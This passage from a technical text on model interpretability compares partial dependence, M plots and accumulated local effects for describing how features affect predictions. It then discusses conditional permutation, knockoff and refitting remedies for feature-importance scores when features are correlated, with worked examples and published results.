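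Each temperature occurs only once in the office data, so the M plot for temperature consists of the predictions for the five real days: 10, 5, 2, 7 and 26 kWh. None of these predictions requires extrapolation. Raising the temperature alone never lowers a prediction in this model, but the curve falls between 0 and 20 degrees because the equipment ran for fewer hours on the milder days. The M plot for temperature therefore includes the effect of running hours.

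Statisticians know this problem from regression as omitted-variable bias. For a linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with normally distributed features, the M plot for $x_2$ has slope $\beta_2 + \beta_1\sigma_{12}/\sigma_{22}$, where $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of the features and $\sigma_{22}$ is the variance of $x_2$. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the M plot for $x_2$ has slope $0.9\beta_1$ even when $\beta_2 = 0$. Grömping points out that Friedman criticised such plots for this reason in the paper that introduced PD.

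### How accumulated local effects work

Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both extrapolation and omitted-variable bias. Like the M plot, ALE uses only observations near the value in question, but it averages differences between predictions instead of the predictions. If the model is $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, raising $x_1$ from 0.3 to 0.4 raises every prediction by 0.1, because the $x_2^2$ term cancels in the difference. Apley and Zhu compare this to the paired differences that experimenters use to remove a nuisance variable.

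The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into bins.
2. For each observation, make one prediction with the feature at the lower edge of its bin and one with it at the upper edge, keep all other features as observed, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the observations is zero.

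With bins of 10 degrees, and values on a boundary assigned to the lower bin, the office data give the following.

| Bin (°C) | Days | Differences (kWh) | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | A, B | 14 − 10 = 4; 5 − 4 = 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 to 20 | C | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 to 30 | D | 7 − 6 = 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 30 to 40 | E | 26 − 22 = 4 | 4 | 7.5 |

The last step centres the curve by subtracting the average running total, counting each day at the total for its bin. The average is (2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 3.5 + 7.5)/5 = 3.7, so the centred curve goes from −3.7 at 0 degrees to 3.8 at 40 degrees. Centring changes only the height of the curve, so the next table compares the three methods by the change from their value at 0 degrees.

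| Change from 0 °C (kWh) | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| M plot | −5 | −8 | −3 | 16 |
| ALE | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The ALE curve never falls, because the model's response to temperature is never negative. It is flat between 10 and 20 degrees, where the only day in the bin had the equipment switched off. PD rises by 2 kWh over the same range because it includes days with eight running hours.

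For a model whose predictions change smoothly, the population version of ALE is

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v) = \int_{z_0}^{v} E\!\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\, X_j = z\right]dz \;-\; c$$

The derivative is the local effect, meaning how fast the prediction changes as feature $j$ changes. The expectation averages it over the conditional distribution of the other features at $z$, and the integral accumulates these averages from the low end of the range, $z_0$, up to $v$. The constant $c$ makes the curve average zero. A tree's predictions are flat within each leaf and jump at the borders, so its derivatives are useless. Apley and Zhu therefore define ALE more generally as the limit of binned differences as the bins become narrower. With bin edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$ and $n_k$ observations in bin $k$, the estimator is

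$$\hat g_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in(z_{k-1},z_k]}\Big[f\big(x_i^{z_k,j}\big) - f\big(x_i^{z_{k-1},j}\big)\Big], \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}_j(v) = \hat g_j(v) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat g_j(x_{ij})$$

where $k(v)$ is the number of the bin that contains $v$.

ALE also takes little computation, since it needs two predictions per observation however many bins there are. PD needs one per observation for every value on the curve, so a curve with 50 values takes 25 times as many predictions as ALE. Zhu and Apley later built importance scores from the same local differences.

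### The same model under all three methods

*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* works through the model $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1+1)x_2$, for which the three methods give very different curves. The feature $x_1$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so every real observation lies on a diagonal line.

For PD, $x_1$ takes the value $z$ while $x_2$ keeps its whole range. Each ICE curve is the straight line $(z+1)x_2$, with slope $x_2$. The mean of $x_2$ is zero, so

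$$\mathrm{PD}_1(z) = (z+1)\,E[X_2] = 0$$

For the M plot, an observation with $x_1=z$ must also have $x_2=z$, which gives

$$M_1(z) = (z+1)z = z^2+z$$

For ALE, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. At $x_1=u$ its average is $u$, and accumulating from −1 gives

$$\int_{-1}^{z} u\,du = \frac{z^2-1}{2}$$

The average of $z^2$ over the interval is 1/3, so the average of this curve is −1/3. Subtracting it leaves the centred curve $z^2/2 - 1/6$. (The chapter prints the constant that centres the curve as −1/3, but it should be +1/3.)

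| $z$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M plot | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| ALE | 0.33 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.33 |

The flat PD curve is correct for a population in which the two features vary independently. In that population, half of the ICE curves would rise and half would fall. In the real population, the two features always vary together. An analyst who concluded from the flat curve that the model ignores $x_1$ would be wrong.

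The M plot shows the model's predictions along the diagonal. It rises to 2 at the right-hand end, but both features change along the way, so the rise can't be attributed to $x_1$ alone.

The ALE curve shows that a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the prediction for observations with negative values and raises it for those with positive values. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives $z^2/2 + z + 1/2$ before centring, and adding this to the uncentred curve for $x_1$ gives the M plot, $z^2+z$. Because the two features move together exactly, ALE divides their combined effect between them.

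The ALE curve has the same height at −1 and 1, but an observation's prediction can still change if $x_1$ moves from one end to the other. For an observation with $x_2 = 1$, it would rise from 0 to 2. Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE or PD curve as the effect of moving one feature across its whole range while the others stay fixed. Such a move would leave the data support, even if the curve's construction did not. They recommend viewing an ALE curve as many local effects joined together, each measured on a different group of observations.

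*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) gives a second example, in which the model has a kink. Again $x_2=x_1$, but $x_1$ is now uniform between 0 and 1. The model is $1-x_1-x_2$ where $x_1+x_2\le1$, and 0 elsewhere. For real observations with $x_1$ above 0.5, small changes in $x_1$ have no effect. ALE correctly falls with a slope of −1 up to 0.5 and is flat afterwards. The M plot bends in the right place but falls with a slope of −2, because it also includes the effect of $x_2$. The PD curve is $(1-x_1)^2/2$, which has no kink and keeps falling until $x_1=1$.

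### Apley and Zhu's demonstrations

Formulas show what each method is meant to measure, but they leave out the errors of fitted models. To include these errors, Apley and Zhu simulated 200 observations along the line $x_2=x_1$, with normal noise (standard deviation 0.05) added to both features. The outcome was exactly $x_1+x_2^2$. They fitted a single decision tree with 100 leaves, a size chosen by cross-validation.

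The correct effect curve would be a straight line for $x_1$ and a parabola for $x_2$. The ALE curves were close to both. The PD curve for $x_1$ was much too high at small values because it used predictions from the empty upper-left corner, and the tree's leaves covering that corner also contained observations with high outcomes. The PD curve for $x_2$ was too low at small values because it used predictions from the opposite corner. The M plots for the two features were nearly identical because each combined the effects of both.

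Apley and Zhu then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome, used neural networks with ten hidden nodes, and repeated the simulation 50 times with new data. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola every time, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. In cross-validation the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance, about the maximum of 97.2% that the noise allowed. The true formula has no interactions, so both methods should have returned the same curves, and the difference must come from the models' behaviour away from the data.

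Apley and Zhu's example with real data is harder to interpret. They trained a network on 17,393 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with 11 features, including the month, the hour and several measures of the weather. The ALE curve for "feeling temperature", which allows for humidity and wind, rose until about 26 °C and then fell. The PD curve for the same network kept rising beyond 40 °C. They prefer the ALE curve because few people want to cycle in extreme heat. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true curve. The gap may also have causes other than extrapolation, since PD and ALE can differ when dependent features interact, even if the model extrapolates perfectly.

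The network had interactions between features. A second-order ALE plot shows how the effect of one feature changes with another. It uses differences of differences across the cells of a two-way grid and removes each feature's separate effect. The interaction between hour and weather spanned about 110 rentals, nearly as much as the separate effect of weather. Bad weather reduced rentals most during rush hour. The apparent increase in rentals during bad weather around midnight disappeared when Apley and Zhu added the separate effects back to the interaction plot.

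PD and ALE can agree on such data. The lecture slides *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot* note that their shapes are often similar, and show this for temperature and humidity in a model of bike rentals. In *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, a random forest predicted apartment prices from features including floor area and number of rooms, which are correlated. The PD and ALE curves for floor area were parallel, and the M plot was steeper.

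### Bins and the points at their edges

An ALE curve depends on the number of bins, and no setting suits every model. According to *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, bins must be narrow where the model's predictions bend sharply, because the estimate treats the effect within each bin as constant. But narrow bins contain few observations, so their averages are unstable. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues also object in *RHALE* that different bin widths can give inconsistent curves. Apley and Zhu put the bin edges at quantiles, so each bin holds about the same number of observations. This avoids nearly empty bins but makes bins wide where data are sparse.

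Wide bins also bring back extrapolation. As *Introduction to Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* explains, ALE moves every observation to both edges of its bin, so nearly all the points it uses are artificial. In the office data, the bin from 30 to 40 degrees requires a prediction for eight running hours at 30 degrees, a combination that never occurred. ALE only limits how far a point can move, so a single bin over the whole range would offer almost no protection against extrapolation.

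Gkolemis and colleagues measured how quickly the protection disappears. They built a model that behaved normally while two features stayed close together, but whose output changed steeply once they moved apart. They calculated the error as the mean squared difference from the true ALE curve, divided by that curve's variance, so a flat line at the correct average would score 1.

| Number of bins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
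|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the ALE estimate | 100.4 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With up to four bins, and again with ten, the estimate was less accurate than a flat line. With 50 bins, it was inaccurate for a different reason, noise from a third feature. The researchers designed this model so that extrapolation would cause large errors, so the results show that such errors are possible, not that they are typical.

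Their remedy, differential accumulated local effects (DALE), replaces the differences with the model's derivative at each real observation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{DALE}}_j(v) = \Delta\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in \text{bin }k}\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_j}$$

where $\Delta$ is the width of a bin. DALE creates no artificial points, so wider bins make the curve coarser without moving any observation. In the experiment above, its error stayed at or below 0.1 for small numbers of bins, although at 50 bins it was as noisy as ordinary ALE. The estimate is unbiased if the model is linear in the feature within each bin.

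Gkolemis and colleagues also trained a large neural network on the bike-rental data. The number of bins hardly mattered for most features, but it did for the hour of the day, where rentals rise and fall quickly. Measured against the curve with 200 bins, ordinary ALE with 25 bins had an error of 0.79, while DALE had an error of 0.03. The 200-bin curve is itself an estimate, so these errors measure how stable the curves are, not how accurate.

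DALE is also faster, because software for neural networks can compute the derivatives for all features in one pass. Curves for all 11 features took 1.4 seconds instead of 10.9. Its main limitation is that it works only for models with useful derivatives. A random forest's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the DALE curve would be flat.

Every version of ALE has trouble with unordered features. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) points out that categories usually have no natural order, so it is unclear which neighbours to compare. Apley and Zhu choose an order before computing the curve, but a different order can produce a different curve.

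### Interactions between dependent features

Grömping's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even with unlimited data and a perfect model. Her example is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$$

with normally distributed features that have means of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 2 and 5. For any one observation the prediction is a straight line in $x_2$, with slope $-0.5+0.1x_1$. The average slope is 0.5, and this is the slope of the PD curve whatever the correlation. The ALE curve is straight only if the features are uncorrelated.

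| Correlation | PD for $x_2$ | ALE for $x_2$, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | $210+0.5x_2$ | $2.3x_2-0.018x_2^2$ |
| 0 | $210+0.5x_2$ | $0.5x_2$ |
| 0.9 | $210+0.5x_2$ | $-1.3x_2+0.018x_2^2$ |

The ALE curve bends because its local slopes are averaged over different observations at different values of $x_2$. At a correlation of −0.9, observations with $x_2=40$ have an average $x_1$ of 13.6, so their average slope is 0.86. At $x_2=60$, the average $x_1$ is 6.4 and the average slope is only 0.14. The curve for $x_2$ alone therefore includes part of the interaction. The M plot has the same kind of squared term, but twice as large. Grömping argues that ALE has the same flaw in its slopes as the M plot has in its predictions, and calls ALE "defective" where correlation and interaction both matter.

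Apley and Zhu had already discussed a similar case, $f=x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. PD for $x_1$ is zero, and ALE is $\tfrac12\rho(x_1^2-1)$. They argue that the ALE curve may be more informative, because if $\rho$ is large and positive, raising $x_1$ lowers most predictions when $x_1$ is negative and raises most of them when it is positive. They also consider the question of which curve is better largely academic, because with a strong interaction nobody should interpret either feature's curve without the interaction plot.

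The reply describes ALE fairly, but it also means that an ALE curve depends on both the model and the data. If the correlation between the features changed, the curve would change shape even if the model stayed the same. An analyst who wants to describe only the model has a good reason to prefer PD, provided that the model extrapolates well.

In Grömping's own tests, random forests predicted poorly away from the training data. One forest explained 95.3% of the variance in its training data, against 96.2% for a regression with the correct formula, but its mean squared error on an even grid over the whole input space was 336, against 0.04 for the regression. That forest's PD curve was nearly flat, while its ALE curve rose in the middle of the range with roughly the slope of the true formula. Grömping accepts that the flaw in ALE seems less pronounced for such models, but she is not confident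 that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable.

Grömping recommends showing PD with its ICE curves and a mark for each real observation. Where correlation is strong, she adds a stratified PD plot. The analyst groups the observations by the correlated feature and draws a PD curve for each group, covering only the range of values found in that group. Grömping applied this to a forest that predicted the fuel economy of 392 cars, which she grouped by horsepower. Predicted fuel economy fell steeply with engine size among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. A single PD or ALE curve would have averaged over this difference.

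Much current advice depends only on whether the features are correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends PD and ICE for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* describes ALE as giving unbiased effects for correlated features. That is true for additive models, in which each feature contributes a separate term, because ALE recovers each term up to a constant however strongly the features depend on one another. PD does the same if the model is additive everywhere, including in regions without data. If the model is a product of one feature's term and a term for the rest, PD recovers the correct shape for that feature under any dependence, while ALE is guaranteed to do so only if the feature is independent of the others.

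Some studies report both PD and ALE curves. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages in Portugal, does so for tenure, age and revenue per worker. It criticises PD because the curve may differ from the average outcome at a given feature value, which it considers the more natural target. But the M plot estimates that average, and ALE generally differs from it too.

### No curve for a single observation

A PD curve is the average of a set of ICE curves, but ALE has no comparable curves for individual observations. Each observation contributes only one difference, in the bin where it lies, not a curve across the feature's range. In the office data, the prediction in the first bin rises by 4 kWh for day A and 1 kWh for day B, but the ALE curve shows only the average rise of 2.5 kWh. If a feature raised half of the predictions in every bin and lowered the other half by the same amount, the ALE curve would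 be flat.

*RHALE* lists this as one of ALE's two main limitations, along with the choice of bins. An analyst can partly correct for it by reporting how much the differences vary within each bin. DALE uses the same variation to calculate a standard error for the curve. The variation would reveal that observations respond differently, but not how each one responds across the rest of the range. Full ICE curves would show that, but they require the extrapolation that ALE is meant to avoid.

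### When a curve can show cause and effect

All three methods describe a model. Analysts often hope to learn about the world as well, for example what would happen to house prices if the air became cleaner. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for PD is the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data:

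$$E\big[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_j=v)\big] = \int E\big[Y\mid X_j=v,\,X_C=x_C\big]\,dP(x_C)$$

Here "do" means that someone sets the feature to $v$ rather than observing that value, and $X_C$ is the set of features to adjust for. PD is the right-hand side when the model replaces the true expectation and $X_C$ contains all the other features. Averaging over everyone's values of $X_C$ removes confounding, which arises when a common cause influences both the feature and the outcome.

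The causal reading holds only if the features in $X_C$ account for all the confounding, none of them is a consequence of feature $j$, and the model is close to the truth. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, adds overlap, meaning that each value of the feature must be possible at every combination of the others, and links this condition to the extrapolation problem. Without overlap, the data contain no information about some of the outcomes in the average, so the model extrapolates to predict them.

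Zhao and Hastie applied this to the Boston Housing data. They assumed that air pollution affects none of the other features and that those features account for all the confounding. Under those assumptions, PD curves from three types of model suggested that pollution had little effect on prices until nitric oxides reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where prices dropped. Zhao and Hastie stress that unmeasured confounding might explain the drop, and that such curves can suggest causal hypotheses but can't replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

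Distance to Boston's employment centres needs a different curve because distance may affect crime and other features of an area. PD holds these features fixed, so it misses any effect that works through them. An area's location is unlikely to be a consequence of its other features, so Zhao and Hastie read the total effect from the plain relation between distance and price, which an M plot shows. Prices rose with distance, whereas a random forest's ICE curves, which hold the other features fixed, fell, mostly very close to the centres. The M plot is therefore useful when a feature causes its correlates and has no confounders of its own. In the office example, temperature determines how long the equipment runs, so the M plot's fall between 0 and 20 degrees could be the true total effect of milder weather.

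ALE does not have the same causal reading as PD, because it averages over the other features' conditional distribution, which changes along the curve. Zhao shows that it corresponds to a different quantity. For a feature with only two values, 0 and 1, the step in the ALE curve can be written as

$$E\big[f(1,X_2)-f(0,X_2)\mid X_1=0\big]$$

This has the form of a natural direct effect, which is the effect of switching $X_1$ from 0 to 1 while $X_2$ stays at the value it would have had at $X_1=0$. For a continuous feature, ALE accumulates many small effects of this kind. This causal interpretation requires that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have no common cause, whereas PD's adjustment for confounders is meant to handle common causes. If $X_2$ is a confounder, each local slope can still be an average causal effect among the observations at that value of $X_1$. But the slopes come from different groups, so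 their sum is not the effect of a large change for any single observation.

Neither PD nor ALE curves can separate the contributions of features that always move together. In Zhao's example, a television forecaster faithfully reads out the results of a weather model, so the forecaster and the model predict rain equally well. Similarly, if $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, then $x_1+x_2$ and $2x_1$ fit the data equally well, but the ALE curve for $x_1$ has a slope of 1 for the first formula and 2 for the second. The slope therefore depends on which formula the learning algorithm produces.

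## Conditional replacement and refitting as remedies for importance scores

ALE keeps an effect curve near the data by changing each observation only slightly. Importance scores need a different solution because shuffling is meant to break the link between a feature and the outcome, and small changes would leave that link mostly intact.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. Conditional replacement still gives the model altered observations, but it draws each new value from the feature's distribution given the other features, so it never marks a man as pregnant. Refitting trains a second model without the feature's information and compares its error with the original model's on real observations.

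### Redrawing a feature given the others

Conditional importance has the same formula as permutation importance. Only the replacement values differ.

In the office data, the two days with eight running hours had temperatures of 0 and 40 degrees, and the two days with two running hours had 10 and 30. To score temperature, an analyst redraws it within each pair, so each day keeps its own temperature half the time and takes its partner's the other half. Day C has no partner and always keeps its own. Every artificial point therefore matches a real day. When days A and E exchange temperatures, the model's predictions for them are each off by 15 kWh. When B and D do, the predictions are each off by 3 kWh. The mean error over all redraws is 4.2 kWh, which is 3.2 kWh more than on the original data, and this increase is temperature's conditional importance.

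Running hours have a conditional importance of zero because conditional replacement gives every day its own value back. This reverses the ranking from ordinary permutation, which gave 7.8 for running hours and 3.7 for temperature when averaged over all pairings.

Most real datasets have few exact matches, so analysts have to approximate the conditional distribution. In 2008, Strobl and colleagues did this for random forests by using each tree's split points on the other features to divide the data into cells, then shuffling the feature only within each cell. Zhu and Apley point out that this works less well when many other features matter, because the cells must then be large to hold enough observations, and shuffling within large cells leads to extrapolation again. A single split on each of ten features produces 1,024 cells, or about two observations per cell in a dataset of 2,000.

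Fisher and colleagues described an alternative that uses regression. The analyst predicts feature $j$ from the other features, calculates the residuals (actual minus predicted values), shuffles the residuals among the observations and adds them back to the predictions:

$$x_{ij}^{c} = m_j(x_{i,-j}) + r_{\pi(i)}, \qquad r_i = x_{ij} - m_j(x_{i,-j})$$

where $m_j$ is the fitted regression and $\pi$ the shuffle. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, give the condition for this to produce correct draws. The residual must be independent of the other features, which is true for jointly normal features but restrictive in general.

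The office data violate it badly. The average temperature is 20 degrees whether the equipment ran for eight hours, two or none, so the regression of temperature on running hours is flat. The residuals are the temperatures minus 20, so shuffling them has the same effect as shuffling the temperatures. Day C, when the equipment did not run, could again receive a temperature of 40 degrees.

### Normal scores and knockoffs

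Shuffled residuals can also push a feature outside its possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues show this for two strongly correlated features that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Some of the new points land outside the square, because a large positive residual can be added to a prediction that is already close to 1. Their solution is to shuffle the residuals on a different scale:

1. Replace each value of every feature by its normal score, which is the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
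2. Regress the scores of feature $j$ on the scores of the other features, using a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the observations and add them back to the predicted scores.
4. Convert each new score into the value of feature $j$ at the same percentile.

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 on the normal scale, and an observation is at the 93rd percentile of the second feature, a score of 1.5. The regression predicts a score of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for the first feature. If the shuffle supplies a residual of −0.5, the new score is 0.85, which is the 80th percentile. The observation gets a fairly high value of the first feature, whereas an ordinary shuffle could have given it any value. The new value stays within the feature's observed range because the last step looks up the percentile among the feature's observed values.

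Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal. This assumption lets each feature have a distribution of any shape, but it restricts how the features can depend on one another and excludes, for example, U-shaped relations. In the office data, the regression on normal scores is still flat, so the method would again shuffle the temperatures as ordinary permutation does. The same would happen with Foote and Krizanc's sine and cosine features.

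Replacement values can also come from knockoffs, which statisticians developed to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without using the outcome. Swapping any group of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. Borgonovo and colleagues generate knockoffs from the normal scores and convert them back in the same way, and the guarantee again requires a Gaussian copula.

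### Training another model

The simplest form of refitting is to leave the feature out, train a new model $f^{-j}$ on the remaining features and see how much the error rises:

$$\mathrm{VI}^{D}_j = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(y_i, f^{-j}(x_{i,-j})\big) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

One remedy is to retrain the model without the feature and subtract the original model's loss from the new model's. Many papers call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". (Hooker and Mentch print the two losses in the opposite order, which would give useful features negative scores.) Permute-and-relearn keeps the feature but shuffles its values before training the new model. Both models then have the same number of features, which makes the comparison fairer. In condition-and-relearn, the analyst trains the new model on values of the feature redrawn from its conditional distribution given the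 other features.

None of these scores requires artificial points, since both models make predictions only for real observations. But the scores describe what a learning algorithm can achieve with and without a feature. An analyst who has to explain a model already in use therefore learns how well a different model would do, which may not help much in understanding how the existing one works. Zhu and Apley object to refitting for this reason, and because the result depends on how the analyst trains the extra models.

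Shuffling before retraining can also produce too many false positives in significance tests. Hooker and colleagues used their ten-feature formula with normally distributed features and added groups of noise features. Each noise feature had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the original ten but added no further information about the outcome. In tests at the 5% level, the noise features should therefore have come out as important about 5% of the time. With permute-and-relearn, the rate was well above 5% in many settings, especially when there were many noise features. It stayed close to 5% when the researchers replaced the noise features with conditional draws or knockoffs.

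The shuffle had removed the noise features' correlation with the original features as well as any link with the outcome, so the two forests differed in more than the information the test was meant to assess. Hooker and colleagues conclude that analysts should ideally combine the remedies, and they call condition-and-relearn "essentially the gold standard".

### Why the scores of correlated features shrink

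Conditional replacement and refitting look very different, but Theorem 2 of Hooker and colleagues shows that they measure the same thing under squared error. Let $f(x) = E[y\mid x]$ be the true regression function. If feature $j$ is missing, or has been replaced by values that contain no further information about the outcome, the best possible prediction is the average of $f$ over the values that the feature could have taken:

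$$f_{-j}(x_{-j}) = \int f(x)\,p(x_j\mid x_{-j})\,dx_j$$

The rise in error from refitting is then

$$E\big[(f(x)-f_{-j}(x_{-j}))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid x_{-j})\big]$$

which is the variance left in the prediction once the other features are known.

The theorem also equates conditional importance with this quantity, but Du and colleagues note that the theorem leaves out a factor of two. Suppose a group of observations agree on all the other features, and the correct prediction is 10 for half of them and 20 for the rest, depending on feature $j$. Without the feature, the best prediction is 15, which is always off by 5, so the squared error rises by 25. Conditional replacement leaves the prediction unchanged half the time and moves it by 10 otherwise, so the squared error rises by 50 on average. The factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect rankings. With other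 loss functions, conditional replacement and refitting can give different results.

Let $R_j^2$ again be the share of feature $j$'s variance that a linear regression on the other features explains. If the features depend on one another linearly, the remaining variance is $s_j^2(1-R_j^2)$. For a linear model, refitting then gives a score of $\beta_j^2 s_j^2(1-R_j^2)$, and conditional replacement gives twice that. Ordinary permutation gives $2\beta_j^2 s_j^2$ whatever the correlation. For a feature with one correlated partner, the conditional score is therefore 75% of the ordinary score at a correlation of 0.5, 19% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99.

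Refitting shrinks the score because the new model can get most of the missing feature's information from the remaining features, which Hooker and colleagues call the compensation effect. Conditional replacement shrinks it because the new values are close to the old ones, so the predictions hardly change.

The effect on rankings can be large. For the ten-feature formula, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the true conditional importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Both then rank below $x_7$, whose importance is about 0.044 even though its coefficient is half theirs. Ordinary permutation, applied to random forests, instead ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ too high.

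The remedies make the results less dependent on the type of model. Hooker and colleagues computed all four scores for forests, neural networks and linear regressions on datasets of 200 observations. At a correlation of 0.9, all four ranked the features in the same order for every type of model, apart from random variation. In Borgonovo and colleagues' experiments, the scores from shuffled normal-scale residuals and from knockoffs were close to the true values for networks and linear regressions, but varied more for forests.

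### Changes on real data

For the Boston Housing regression with products of features, the size of the correction depended heavily on the replacement method. The table shows the scores of ZN (the share of land zoned for large plots), which ranked first under the ordinary shuffle.

| Replacement method | Score of ZN in the regression |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | about 220 |
| Gaussian knockoffs | 54 |
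| Residuals shuffled on the normal scale | 0.72 |

With the shuffled residuals, property tax and highway access became the most important features, as they were for the neural network. The number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents remained the most important in the random forest, which the ordinary shuffle had hardly affected.

Borgonovo and colleagues also compared the regression's predictions under the two shuffles. The ordinary shuffle of ZN produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and the restricted shuffle removed most of it. This comparison is useful with any importance score because it shows whether a few absurd predictions are responsible for a high score.

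Hooker and colleagues used the hourly bike-rental data to compare ordinary permutation importance with permute-and-relearn. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of rentals from 14 features. Most features ranked similarly under both methods, but temperature was important under ordinary permutation and quite unimportant after relearning. The researchers warn that an analyst selecting features by the ordinary scores might have kept temperature instead of the year.

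A likely explanation is that a new forest can use the month, the season and the "feeling temperature", which follows the measured temperature closely, in place of the measured temperature. No other feature is as good a substitute for the year, which captures the growth of the rental scheme. Dropping the measured temperature would reduce accuracy only slightly, but it would be wrong to conclude that temperature has little to do with cycling.

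### Errors and costs of the conditional sampler

The two restricted scores for ZN differ by a factor of 75. If a Gaussian copula described the Boston data and the regression predicted perfectly, both would estimate the same quantity, so the gap suggests that at least one of the samplers misses part of the dependence. The lower score isn't necessarily better, because a regression that overfits the training data leaves residuals that are too small, and shuffling them changes the feature's values very little. If the residuals were all zero, every feature would score zero.

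It is just as easy to err in the other direction, by assuming too little dependence between features, which makes the score too high. Suppose two standardised normal features have a correlation of 0.9, and the sampler assumes a correlation of $r$. For a linear function with a coefficient of 1 on the replaced feature, the score is $2 - 2(0.9)r$. The correct sampler gives 0.38. One that assumes a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.56, nearly 50% too much, and one that ignores the dependence gives 2, the ordinary permutation score. These errors occur even when the function is known, and a fitted model can add extrapolation errors.

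Hooker and colleagues could calculate the conditional distribution exactly in their simulations because they had chosen it. They say this will "rarely if ever" be possible in practice. With many features, the conditional distribution can be as hard to learn as the outcome.

Refitting avoids that problem but needs a new training run for every feature. Conditional replacement also needs a regression or other sampler for each feature, but it doesn't retrain the original model, which saves time when that model is slow to train. In a comparison of methods by Du and colleagues, leaving features out and conditional permutation both have the highest of three ratings for computation, and ordinary permutation has the lowest. Hooker and colleagues state the need for extra fitting in their subtitle, "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model".

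### Features that duplicate each other

Better samplers and faster training would not fix the scores of duplicate features. Du and colleagues consider a model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Each feature is redundant once the other is known, so both have a conditional importance of zero, however large the coefficients are. An analyst who removed every feature with a score of zero would remove both, leaving the model with no features to predict from.

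The duplication can also be one-sided. Suppose $x_1$ is the square of $x_2$, and $x_2$ is symmetric around zero. Then $x_2$ determines $x_1$, but $x_1$ leaves the sign of $x_2$ unknown. If the outcome depends only on $x_1$, both features still score zero, because $x_1$ is redundant given $x_2$ and the sign of $x_2$ doesn't affect the outcome.

Even near-duplicate features can distort a ranking. In an example by Zhu and Apley, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated and $x_3$ is independent of both. If $x_1$ has a coefficient of 1 and $x_3$ has a coefficient of 0.5, the formula above ranks $x_1$ below $x_3$ whenever the correlation exceeds 0.87. Zhu and Apley consider this underestimation as serious as extrapolation, and reject conditional scores as measures of importance.

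Conditional scores are appropriate for some purposes. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for a laboratory test needs to know what the test adds to the other measurements, so a score of zero for a duplicate is correct. Du and colleagues accept conditional scores for selecting and acquiring features. The scores are misleading when the aim is to find out which inputs a model uses, as in an audit for proxies of a sensitive attribute. Even if a model based every decision on one of two duplicates, neither would receive a positive score.

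### Scoring features in groups

The most direct answer is to remove correlated features together. Hooker and colleagues call the joint removal or permutation of pairs, followed by relearning, the most reliable check they know of for the compensation effect. If the pair is independent of all other features and the model is linear with standardised features, the loss from removing both is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2) = \beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+2\rho\beta_1\beta_2$$

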